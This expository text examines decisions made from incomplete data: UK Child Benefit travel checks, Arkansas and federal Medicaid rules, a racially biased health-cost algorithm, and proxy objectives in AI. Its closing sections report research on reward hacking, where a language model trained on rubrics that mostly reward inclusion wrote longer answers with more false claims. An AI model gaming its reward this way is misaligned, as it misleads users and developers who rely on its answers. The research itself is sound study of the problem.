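This calculation assumes that one missing return triggers a flag and that later travel does not clear it. At least one case fits that assumption. In The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*, Jess Paine says that HMRC stopped her benefit over a flight in March 2024, although she had been in and out of the country three times in 2025.

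The calculation also assumes that gaps are independent, so that a missing return on one trip does not make another more likely. This is doubtful because a Belfast family that likes to fly home through Dublin will probably do it again. In the extreme case, 2% of returns are missing because 2% of families always use Dublin. HMRC would then flag the same 2% of families whether it looked back one year or five.

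The steady match rate suggests that the real effect was much smaller than in the example. If gaps had been independent, false flags would have multiplied and the share of matching records would have risen noticeably. But the longer look-back did add some errors, such as HMRC enquiries into absences that had ended before the child was born.

### What the rollout found

HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries by October 2025, when claimants' complaints and press reports made the problem obvious. At the end of the month it stopped opening new ones. It brought back a simpler payroll check and let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK.

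By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 38% of the claimants as ineligible. The National Audit Office said in its press release that "over 8000" eligible people lost payments without warning. This figure appears to refer to the 8,829 people in the table whom HMRC confirmed as eligible. It leaves out the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after the late payroll check. HMRC had suspended payments to both groups, or 14,156 people (59% of the enquiries).

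An upfront payroll check would have spared most of the 5,327, and perhaps some of those who proved their eligibility before the check returned. But most of the 8,829 would probably still have lost their payments for a time. Payroll records also leave out UK residents who are self-employed or out of work.

The Belfast-to-Dublin route also explains only a small share of the false flags. Marks (2026), a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, gives results up to 27 July 2026. Of 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, 744 (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% in the rest of the UK. But those 744 were only about 5% of the 14,400 people HMRC had confirmed as eligible by then. The others lived elsewhere in the UK, so most of the false flags must have had other causes.

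Athow told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. But if nine in ten of those were also false alarms, a breakdown of the results by region would have shown the problem.

The count of ineligible people is also uncertain, because it includes people who never replied. The count was about 1,000 at the end of December 2025 and 9,600 at the end of February. In January, Marks told the committee that about 5,600 enquiries were still open because the claimants had not responded, and that HMRC deemed these claimants to have left the country. HMRC was again treating missing information, this time a reply, as evidence that someone lived abroad.

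A missing reply is better evidence than a missing flight, since a family living in the UK would usually notice that its payments had stopped. But it isn't conclusive. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reports that Tina Pearson, who has no passport, thought her letter was a scam and ignored it until her money didn't arrive. By July, claimants' challenges had helped reduce the count of ineligible people to 9,300. The pilot's count of ineligible people had also fallen. In November 2025 Tomlinson reported that 933 of the 3,656 people were eligible, but the National Audit Office later counted 1,411.

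### The case for the checks

The checks still found thousands of people who were not entitled to the money. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The £60 million works out at about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or more than four years of payments for one child, so it presumably includes payments that HMRC would otherwise have made in future years. HMRC could instead have asked all claimants to confirm their eligibility regularly, but that would have burdened millions of families. With the travel checks, HMRC contacted less than 2% of the claimants in the pilot sample.

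The ineligible share fell from 54% of matches in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision to accept confirmation by phone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably made eligibility easier to confirm. HMRC adds that the late payroll check was less thorough than the original and favoured claimants. If so, some of the 14,156 people were not eligible. The longer look-back may also have contributed by bringing in more false flags. Moving the payroll check cannot explain the fall, because both percentages include the people the check removed.

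The burden on eligible claimants is harder to measure. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long they had waited on average for their money, but it had closed 76% of their cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It took more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

### Trips that nobody took

Some claimants had the opposite problem, a record of a journey they never took. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data can include people who cancel or miss their flights. Paine never checked in for the March 2024 flight, which was for a work trip to Mexico that did not go ahead as planned. Another mother told The Detail that she had booked a holiday in Portugal but was too ill to travel.

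In these cases there was no return to record, so better data on arrivals by ferry, train or land would not have helped. HMRC would have needed confirmation that the person had boarded the plane. HMRC's process gave Maria and Paine the same result, but because of different errors. In the terms used earlier for diagnosis codes, the record of returns lacked sensitivity because it missed Maria's return, and the record of departures lacked specificity because it included a departure Paine never made.

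### The 2026 redesign

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with about 50 new enquiries a week. It now checks payroll records first and gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends any payment. If they don't reply, they have another month before HMRC decides whether to end the claim. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to its matching, and HMRC excludes absences from before the child was born.

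HMRC also excludes people in Northern Ireland who leave the UK through the Republic of Ireland. As HMRC describes it, this exclusion would not cover Maria, who flew directly from Belfast to Italy. HMRC at first excluded Northern Irish claimants with other destinations too, but it brought them back into the checks in April because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's. Someone who made the same trip as Maria could therefore still get a letter, unless the payroll check removes her, but she would keep her payments while she replied.

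By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. But the first rollout included people whom an upfront payroll check would have removed. Without the 5,327 whom the late check found, its figure is about 51%, so the new results don't yet show better targeting. They may also change considerably as HMRC closes more cases. In the first rollout, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, because ineligible claims took longer to settle.

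In 2024 the government forecast that the scheme would save £350 million over five years, but Marks expects it to save less. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is discussing a longer look-back period with the Home Office. HMRC plans to exclude absences from before a person's Child Benefit award, but a longer period would still include more journeys home that are missing from the data.

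## Needs that have no field: care hours and medical exemptions in US Medicaid

The UK travel data missed some journeys but had a place to record each one. Other decisions depend on facts that the data have no field for, such as how much help a disabled person needs or whether someone is well enough to work. Both facts matter in Medicaid, which the US federal government and the states jointly fund and each state runs under federal rules. Medicaid pays for home care and, in most states, for the ordinary health care of adults on low incomes.

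### How Arkansas set hours of care

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help to get out of bed, wash and use the bathroom. When she joined the Arkansas programme, a nurse gave her 56 hours of care a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor asked her the usual questions, typed the answers into a computer and told her she would get 32 hours, although her condition had not improved.

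The algorithm the state had started using sorted people into 23 groups, based on inputs that included fever, weight loss and ventilator use. For some people, a score of 3 instead of 4 on one item meant dozens fewer hours of care a month. The algorithm determined only how much care each group got relative to the others, and the state decided the number of hours. A nurse who thought a client needed more time than others in the same group had no field she could use to change the result.

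Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor and the president of interRAI, had worked on such algorithms since the 1980s. He argued that studies support them and that they help officials share out a limited budget. Arkansas officials said that the nurses' discretion had invited favouritism, that the new assessment was more objective and that many people had gained hours. Clients replied that the state had no evidence of favouritism and no figures on how many people had gained or lost hours. Fries thought Arkansas had introduced the system badly. He had advised officials to protect existing clients from sudden cuts and to let staff adjust the results, but he said they ignored him.

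### One bug and one disputed choice

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in federal court in 2016. During the hearing, De Liban asked Fries to use the assessment of one client, an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs, to work out her group. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state restored her hours.

The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later reported that this omission had adversely affected about 19% of the programme's beneficiaries. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which caused wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few care hours.

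The cerebral palsy fault was a bug, and the vendor's president accepted the blame for it. The diabetes omission is harder to classify. The vendor believed it had the right version, and New York used the same one. Fries denied that it was an error and called the choice between the versions very marginal, though he found the more common version a slightly better match for Arkansas. The omission was a bug if Arkansas had adopted the version that counts diabetes, but if the state had adopted whatever the vendor supplied, it was a specification choice that state officials did not know they had made. New York decided to keep the version without diabetes, so the omission is policy there.

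The judge ruled against the state, which then changed its notices, told people which of their answers had changed since the last assessment, and resumed using the algorithm. When officials discussed whether to compensate people for the cerebral palsy bug, some suggested that anyone who had not appealed had given up the right to object. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a fault the department had not found. One official eventually argued that compensating people was right.

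Arkansas stopped using the algorithm in 2018. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers who fought it, reports that a simpler system then found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many of them lost it before they could appeal. The lawyers write that they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. They sued the responsible officials personally, and the officials lost their claim to *qualified immunity*, which usually protects them from such suits. The state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix its appeals process. This is the claimants' account, and the 30% figure alone does not show how many people the new system wrongly excluded.

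### Who counts as medically frail

A 2025 federal law made a different missing fact important. It applies mainly to the nearly 20 million adults who gained Medicaid when most states expanded the programme. From January 2027 they must show that each month they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours or earn at least $580. CMS, the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, describes the aims as economic stability, self-sufficiency and independence (CMS, 2026). Supporters also want to stop people from getting benefits they don't deserve.

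The law exempts several groups, including parents of young children and people who are "medically frail". It names five kinds of medically frail people:

- people who are blind or disabled under the definition in the Social Security Act
- people with a substance use disorder
- people with a disabling mental disorder
- people with a physical, intellectual or developmental disability that makes a basic activity such as bathing or eating much harder
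- people with a serious or complex medical condition

The federal rule of June 2026, CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), prevents states from exempting people solely because their records contain a diagnosis code from an approved list. States must still draw up lists of codes, but they must also verify that the condition "significantly impairs" the person's ability to meet the requirement. CMS argues that a diagnosis alone would exempt many people who can manage 80 hours a month, since HIV, for example, may disable one person and barely affect another. It would not normally expect asthma, high blood pressure or diabetes to qualify anyone.

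That argument is sound but incomplete. A diagnosis is a poor measure of what someone can do, but states then need a better one. The National Council on Disability (NCD, 2026) has asked CMS what objective standard states should use. In Disability Scoop's *Medicaid Changes Will Push People With Disabilities Off Program, Advocates Warn* (2026), Jennifer Mathis of the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law calls a case-by-case analysis "simply unworkable" and argues that Congress meant the categories themselves to qualify people. CMS declined to define several of the categories more closely, saying that a single standard would be too difficult to write.

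### What an insurance claim leaves out

States must first try to verify an exemption from data they already hold, mainly insurance claims. A claim is a bill that identifies the patient, date, service and diagnosis, which the insurer needs to decide what to pay. The form has no field for whether the patient could stock shelves for 20 hours a week, because the payment doesn't depend on it. CMS acknowledges in its impact analysis that Medicaid's administrative data do not capture work or disability status, and it took its estimates partly from surveys.

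States can look for indirect signs of frailty. CMS suggests combining diagnoses with the services a person has used, or calculating a score for how ill the person is. *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), by the US health-policy organisation KFF, adds prescriptions and medical equipment. But all of these measure the care a person has received, so they will miss someone with severe depression who avoids doctors and will classify someone who holds down a job between dialysis sessions as frail.

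More detailed lists of diagnoses won't solve this. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Nebraska, the first state to start, has a nearly 300-page index of diagnosis and procedure codes. But even a precise code doesn't record how a disease affects a particular person's working week. The diagnosis may also be missing, since doctors leave many cases of depression and anxiety uncoded. New applicants may have no claims at all.

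CMS expects the automatic checks to leave many cases unresolved. Its estimate of postage costs assumes that states will be unable to verify 8 million of 20 million people from existing data. The 8 million are drawn from everyone subject to the checks, including people who work, so the estimate does not show how many are frail.

### Twelve months of claims for a lifelong condition

When states check for medical frailty, they cannot use information more than 12 months old. CMS reasons that older information may not reflect a person's current condition. That reasoning fits pneumonia or a broken arm better than an amputation, which CMS lists among the injuries that could qualify someone. If a surgeon removed a man's leg four years ago, the state cannot use the claim for the operation. It can use a claim from the past year that records the missing leg, but one exists only if he saw a doctor who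 had a reason to code it.

States must also recheck the exemption at least once a year, and may recheck it every six months. Manatt's *CMS Issues Initial Guidance on Work Reporting Requirements, Leaves Key Questions Unanswered*, written before the rule came out, listed long-term exemptions for lifelong conditions as undecided. CMS chose not to allow them for medical frailty.

It did allow them for some veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) rates veterans' disabilities and marks each total disability as permanent or temporary. Once a state has verified a permanent rating, it must not check again. VA's records have a value for "permanent" and insurance claims do not, which partly explains the difference. But even if a doctor's form included a box for "permanent", which would be easy to add, the rule would still require the state to recheck that patient every year.

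Gaps in the data can add up over repeated checks, as they can over a longer look-back in the UK travel data. Suppose that in any given year, 90% of people with a permanent condition have a claim that verifies their exemption. If the missing claims are random, only about 35% (0.9 to the power of 10) will pass ten yearly checks in a row, and the rest will have to send in evidence at least once, although their condition hasn't changed. If the same people lack a claim every year because they rarely see a doctor, only 10% are affected, but they have to prove the same condition ten times.

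### From a missing claim to a lost exemption

CMS recognises that a missing claim proves little. Its rule forbids states to refuse the exemption just because a person has no claims, or none with a listed code. For claims, CMS has therefore adopted the open-world assumption, so a missing claim means "unknown". But the state still has to decide whether to keep paying for the person's health care, and the rule sets out how:

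1. The state checks all the reliable data it has, including claims and payroll records. If these settle the matter, the person doesn't have to do anything.
2. If they don't, the state sends a notice. The person has 30 days from receiving it to prove that they meet the requirement or are exempt, and anyone already enrolled stays covered in the meantime.
3. If the person sends no satisfactory proof, the state looks for another ground on which they could qualify for Medicaid.
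4. If it finds none, it refuses the application or ends the coverage by the end of the following month. The person can ask for a hearing or apply again.

This process allows a missing reply, but not a missing claim, to count as a "no". The UK Child Benefit checks also counted a missing reply that way. The American process is less harsh in one respect, because people keep their coverage while they answer.

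Until the end of 2027, states may also accept a person's own declaration of frailty, made under penalty of perjury, whenever the state's data are insufficient. From 2028, they may accept only one such declaration per continuous period of enrolment, and after that the person needs data or documents. CMS argues that insured people can see a doctor, that their visits will generate claims, and that the need for evidence will encourage them to get care.

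This may work for people whose only problem was a lack of past treatment. But the new claims will contain diagnoses and services, like the old ones, so a state may still need a doctor's opinion on whether the patient can work. KFF reports that when New Hampshire required such opinions for an earlier work requirement, primary care doctors often resisted signing the forms. Doctors also have a financial interest in their patients' coverage, so states have reason to be cautious about their opinions.

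For most other exemptions, CMS requires states to accept other information when no document is reasonably available. The text of the rule excludes medical frailty from this protection. If auditors find that a state often approved people as frail with little support, the state has broken the rule, and KFF warns that it could face financial penalties. Officials therefore have a reason to ask for more paperwork in doubtful cases.

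### Nebraska's first results

Nebraska applied its Medicaid work reporting requirement to new applicants from May 2026 and to people already enrolled from July. Georgetown CCF's *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), written by Joan Alker, a critic of the requirement, summarises the state's first figures. At least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it. Of the people who lost coverage at renewal, 92% lost it because they had not supplied information the state asked for. Of those who kept it, 61% were exempt, mostly because they were parents or medically frail.

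Alker concludes that paperwork, not a failure to work, caused the great majority of losses. The 92% figure measures how these cases ended, but not how many of the people were entitled to stay. It would include someone who was too ill to deal with the letter, but also someone who had found a job with health insurance, or who knew that they didn't qualify and saw no point in replying. Nebraska would have to contact a sample of these people to find out how many were eligible.

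The 61% figure has a similar limit. It combines parents, whose children are often already in the state's files, with people who are medically frail, so it is weak evidence of how well the state recognises frailty. It also covers only people who kept their coverage, so it would leave out any frail person who lost coverage after failing to prove their frailty.

Alker also points out that 2,449 people kept their coverage through work or other activities, 97% of them by meeting the income threshold. She takes this as a sign that automatic checks work, and they probably do for people with ordinary wages. But only about 70 people qualified in any other way, such as by studying or volunteering. Either few people on Medicaid do these things enough to qualify, or few managed to prove it.

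Nebraska recorded 4,434 new applicants as unable to enrol for "any other reason", four times as many as the 1,090 known losses. This is the largest number in the summary and the least informative, because the category may include people who didn't complete the work-requirement paperwork, people whose income was too high, or both. The state's reporting form has the same fault as the foot field in Arkansas, since one value covers situations that call for different responses.

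CMS forecasts that, nationally, 12% of the people subject to the requirement will not meet it, and that a further 7% of those who do meet it or have an exception will lose coverage for procedural reasons. It puts the total loss at about 15% of the whole group, or just over 3 million people a year once the requirement is fully in force. CMS describes a calculation in which the 7% does not apply to people exempt as medically frail. But that method gives a total of about 13.6%, while applying the 7% to everyone gives 15.3%, so it is unclear whether CMS expects frail people to lose coverage over paperwork.

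### Who has to act when the record is silent

The federal government's main answer to worries about paperwork is that most people shouldn't have to do any. Dan Brillman, a CMS official, told reporters that if state data show someone is working or exempt, "that person should not have to track down paperwork to prove it". This helps people whose wages appear in a payroll file, but not those whose exemption depends on something the data leave out. For them, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, meaning who has to act when the information is missing.

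Take 1,000 people whom a state cannot verify from its data, and suppose that 600 are medically frail and the other 400 are able to work but don't. The state could use one of three defaults:

- It ends coverage unless the person proves frailty with documents. Suppose that 15% of the frail people fail to do so.
- It ends coverage unless the person signs a declaration. Suppose that 5% of the frail people never return the form, and a quarter of the others sign it falsely.
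- It continues coverage unless officials find evidence that the person can work. Suppose that they find it for 40% of the people who can.

| Default | Frail people who lose coverage | Others who keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person must send documents | 90 | 0 |
| The person must sign a declaration | 30 | 100 |
| The state must find evidence | 0 | 240 |

Every row has the same record and a different default. The best default depends on how much worse it is to take insurance from a frail person than to leave it with someone who should have lost it. With these invented numbers, requiring documents causes the least harm if the first error is less than about 1.7 times as bad as the second. Accepting declarations is best between 1.7 and about 4.7 times, and above that it is best to make the state find the evidence. Nobody has the real numbers, but CMS still chose among these defaults in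 its rule, which lets states accept declarations freely until 2028 and then requires documents in most repeat cases.

Putting the burden of proof on the person can be justified, because only they and their doctor know how an illness affects them, and officials would find it hard to prove that someone can work. CMS also expects that people who enrolled improperly will seldom answer a request for documents, so a missing reply is some evidence against a person. But illness can also stop people from replying. Someone with a severe mental disorder may be clearly exempt but unable to deal with a form in 30 days, so their missing reply is weak evidence that they can work.

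On November 13, 2026, after states warned that they weren't ready, CMS announced an optional delay to the work requirement (Nather and Bettelheim, *Trump administration delays Medicaid work requirements by six months*, 2026). States that choose the delay will still check everyone from January, but they won't refuse or remove anyone solely for missing the requirement until July 2027 (Inquisitr, *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule*, 2026). These states will therefore have a list of people they would have removed, and several months to find out how many of them are exempt.

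States have until December 11, 2026 to decide whether to delay enforcement. A week after the announcement, four states planned to delay, including California and Connecticut (Casolo, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, 2026). By November 24, about a dozen did (ABC News, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*, 2026). Iowa, which set its own start date of December 1, told reporters that it would not use the extra time. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the requirement. Unless they succeed, people in the states that delay can lose coverage starting in July for the same missing documents.

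## Objectives that leave out what matters

The goal that engineers give a learning system can leave out something that matters, just as an insurance claim has no field for whether a patient can work. Engineers often cannot measure exactly what they want, so they train the system to maximise a measurable substitute, called a *proxy objective*. An *omitted feature* is something that matters to the engineers but is missing from the proxy objective.

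Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every minute it takes and five points for every flower bed it crosses. Its designers did not think to include whether the parcels arrive intact, which has the same effect as including it with a weight of zero. If throwing parcels over the fence saves a minute, the robot's score goes up by one point however many break, so training will steer it towards throwing them.

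A weight of zero is as ambiguous as a 0 in the gait field. It can mean that the designers considered a feature and didn't care about it, or that they never thought of it. Ordinary training treats both cases the same way.

### How optimisation uses up an omitted feature

Omitting a feature does little harm if the system's actions don't affect it. The parcels break because careful handling takes time, and the score counts time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a general model of this kind of trade-off, involving a person and a robot, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

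In the model, the world has L attributes, and the person's true utility U rises with each of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot maximizes a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof is that otherwise the robot could slightly lower an omitted attribute that was still above its floor and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

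This need not be disastrous. For example, suppose two attributes, a and b, share 10 units of a resource, so a + b = 10. The true value is √a + √b, but the proxy includes only √a. The last column shows the true value if logarithms replace the square roots.

| a | b | Proxy, √a | True value, √a + √b | True value with logarithms, ln a + ln b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
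| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.16 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | No finite value |

An even split is best, but maximising the proxy moves everything to a. Moving the last unit from b to a raises √a by only 0.16 and lowers √b by 1. The sum √a + √b falls no lower than 3.16, but if logarithms replaced the square roots, the sum would fall without limit as b approached zero.

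The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss:

- For every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is *compact*, which here means roughly that it does not stretch to infinity. If any attribute moves far enough in any direction, the world becomes either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

If both conditions hold, maximising any incomplete proxy that rises with its attributes eventually brings the true utility down to u or below, however low u is. This is true whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimises it. The square-root example fails the second condition for any u below 3.16, because b cannot go below zero.

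The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee of this kind. If the true value were a + b, every split would be worth 10 and the robot would do no harm by favouring a. The loss comes from diminishing returns, where each further unit of a adds less value and each further unit taken from b removes more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a version of diminishing returns is enough to satisfy the condition.

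They apply the model to a system that ranks posts for a website. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can total at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure, so the proxy contains only those two.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two attributes at 6 each, for a total of 18. Optimising the proxy can at first raise the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, by which point the total has fallen to 14.1. A designer who checked the results early would have concluded that the objective worked.

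The theorem describes optimisation carried to its limit, and a weaker system might stop while everyone is still better off. It also assumes that all the attributes compete. If diverse content kept people on the site and so raised revenue, maximising revenue would protect some of the diversity. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that severe failure can also arise without omission, when a proxy gives even a small reward for something that is only a means to the goal.

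### Health costs in place of health needs

A well-documented case of an incomplete objective comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to choose patients. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, predictions and outcomes of one widely used tool at a large academic hospital.

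The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the total cost of their care in the next. The hospital automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The tool used cost as a measure of need, which was reasonable because sicker people usually receive more care. But total cost does not include care that a patient needed and never received. If a patient misses an operation because they cannot take time off work, it adds $0 to their total, the same as if they had never needed it. The tool therefore learned to treat patients who went without needed care as if they had not needed it.

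Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. At the 97th percentile of scores, the Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and the White patients 3.8. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

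The tool was nevertheless good at predicting costs. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong.

The researchers found that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. The gap was not visible in average spending, which was higher for Black patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker.

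Poor patients can have trouble reaching a doctor even with insurance, because of transport, work or childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues add that some Black patients distrust the health system, and that doctors may treat them differently. Some of the cost gap reflects a different mix of care rather than missing care, since Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprints a 2020 comment by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus that describes access to care as an unobserved variable between need and cost. Access to care is therefore a latent variable in a missingness graph.

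The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how much the disparity affected who was selected. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is an upper estimate of what better software could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year that a real tool would have to predict.

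In a more practical test, the researchers changed the *label*, the outcome a model learns to predict. They trained three models in the same way on the same kind of data, each with a different label. One label, "avoidable cost", covers emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
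| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but that group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. This difference matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

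The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its White patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, keeping the rest of the model the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

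The new label has a milder form of the old problem, because diagnosis codes miss more conditions in patients who rarely see a doctor. If Black patients had less access to care, the true difference is probably larger than 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions.

The case also differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the tool only predicted costs and could not raise its score by making anyone sicker. The harm came from ranking people by a measure that left out part of their need.

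### A robot that has never met lava

Obermeyer and colleagues could correct the label because they knew which feature was missing. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to protect a robot from features that its designer had never thought of. In their example, an engineer writes a *reward function*, a rule that scores what the robot does. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and she tests it where these are the only kinds of terrain. The robot later drives into a field of lava because she specified no penalty for lava.

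*Inverse reward design* treats the function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, not as the definition of it. It assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote and w* for the weights that reflect what she wants, the chance that she would write w̃ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

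φ̃ is the average mix of features, such as time spent on grass, that the robot encounters in the *training* environment when it follows w̃. The number β reflects how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*.

Suppose the true weight for a square of lava could be −10, 0 or +10, each equally likely at first. The training ground has no lava, so all three weights would have led to the same behaviour there. Alice's function therefore gives no evidence about which is right, and they remain equally likely. Now suppose that every step subtracts one point and the robot can either take five steps, one of them across lava, or go around in nine.

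| How the robot plans | Score across the lava | Score for the detour | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes Alice's weight of 0 literally | −5 | −9 | Across the lava |
| Uses the average of the three weights | −5 | −9 | Across the lava |
| Assumes the worst of the three weights | −15 | −9 | Detour |

The middle row shows that uncertainty alone does not keep the robot safe, because the average of the three weights is still zero. The robot also has to plan cautiously, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it choose the route with the best worst case.

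The method resembles the coverage condition for records. Alice's function covers only the terrain she had in mind, so the lack of a penalty for lava means "unknown". If the training ground had contained puddles on the shortest route and Alice had set no penalty for them, the robot would have some evidence that she didn't mind puddles.

The researchers also tested the method without giving the robot any direct indicator of lava. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. Alice's function came from 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. On new maps with 5% lava, the robot that used inverse reward design still avoided the lava.

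All the methods did much worse when software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had to give each lava square one of those three, and it was fairly likely to label at least one of them as the target. By the time the robot planned its route, most of the evidence that the lava squares were unusual was gone, much as a form loses a refusal to answer when it stores it as "no".

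This caution has a drawback, since the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The method also needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of features, and they note that if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no such sum would describe what Alice wants. The follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), also uses weighted sums and still needs the features to be written or learned in advance.

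### Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion

Developers now use *rubrics* to train language models on open-ended questions. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A second model, the *judge*, determines which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually those criteria's share of the total weight. A rubric is easier to inspect than a single overall score, but an error that no criterion covers does not lower the reward.

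Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined 12,956 criteria for 500 questions from a medical training set. Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. The largest type, with about half of all the weight, required a specific statement, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. Criteria that rewarded an answer for avoiding something, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules, carried 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% went to criteria that did neither.

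The imbalance arises because an expert can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way an answer might be wrong, irrelevant or too long.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions to see what such rubrics teach. Their judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria, so misapplied criteria should explain only part of any problem. The panel then compared answers from the trained and original models. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it could see the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it could not.

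The table gives the panel's average scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The model met 42.5% of the criteria that required it to include something, up from 27.6%, but its score on the criteria that required it to avoid something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

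The omitted-attribute model predicts this pattern, with conciseness and accuracy as b. But Mahmoud and colleagues warn that their evidence is correlational. They did not train a second model on a rebalanced rubric to test whether the imbalance caused the decline, and they ran each training set-up only once.

The panel's verdict also depends on its instructions. When the judges had no rubric, their prompt told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. However, the same trained model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.32 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. HealthBench also puts most of its weight on inclusion (76.1%, against 22.5% for avoidance), so it may have the same blind spot. Still, a reader who trusts the doctors' criteria more than the panel could conclude that training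 helped.

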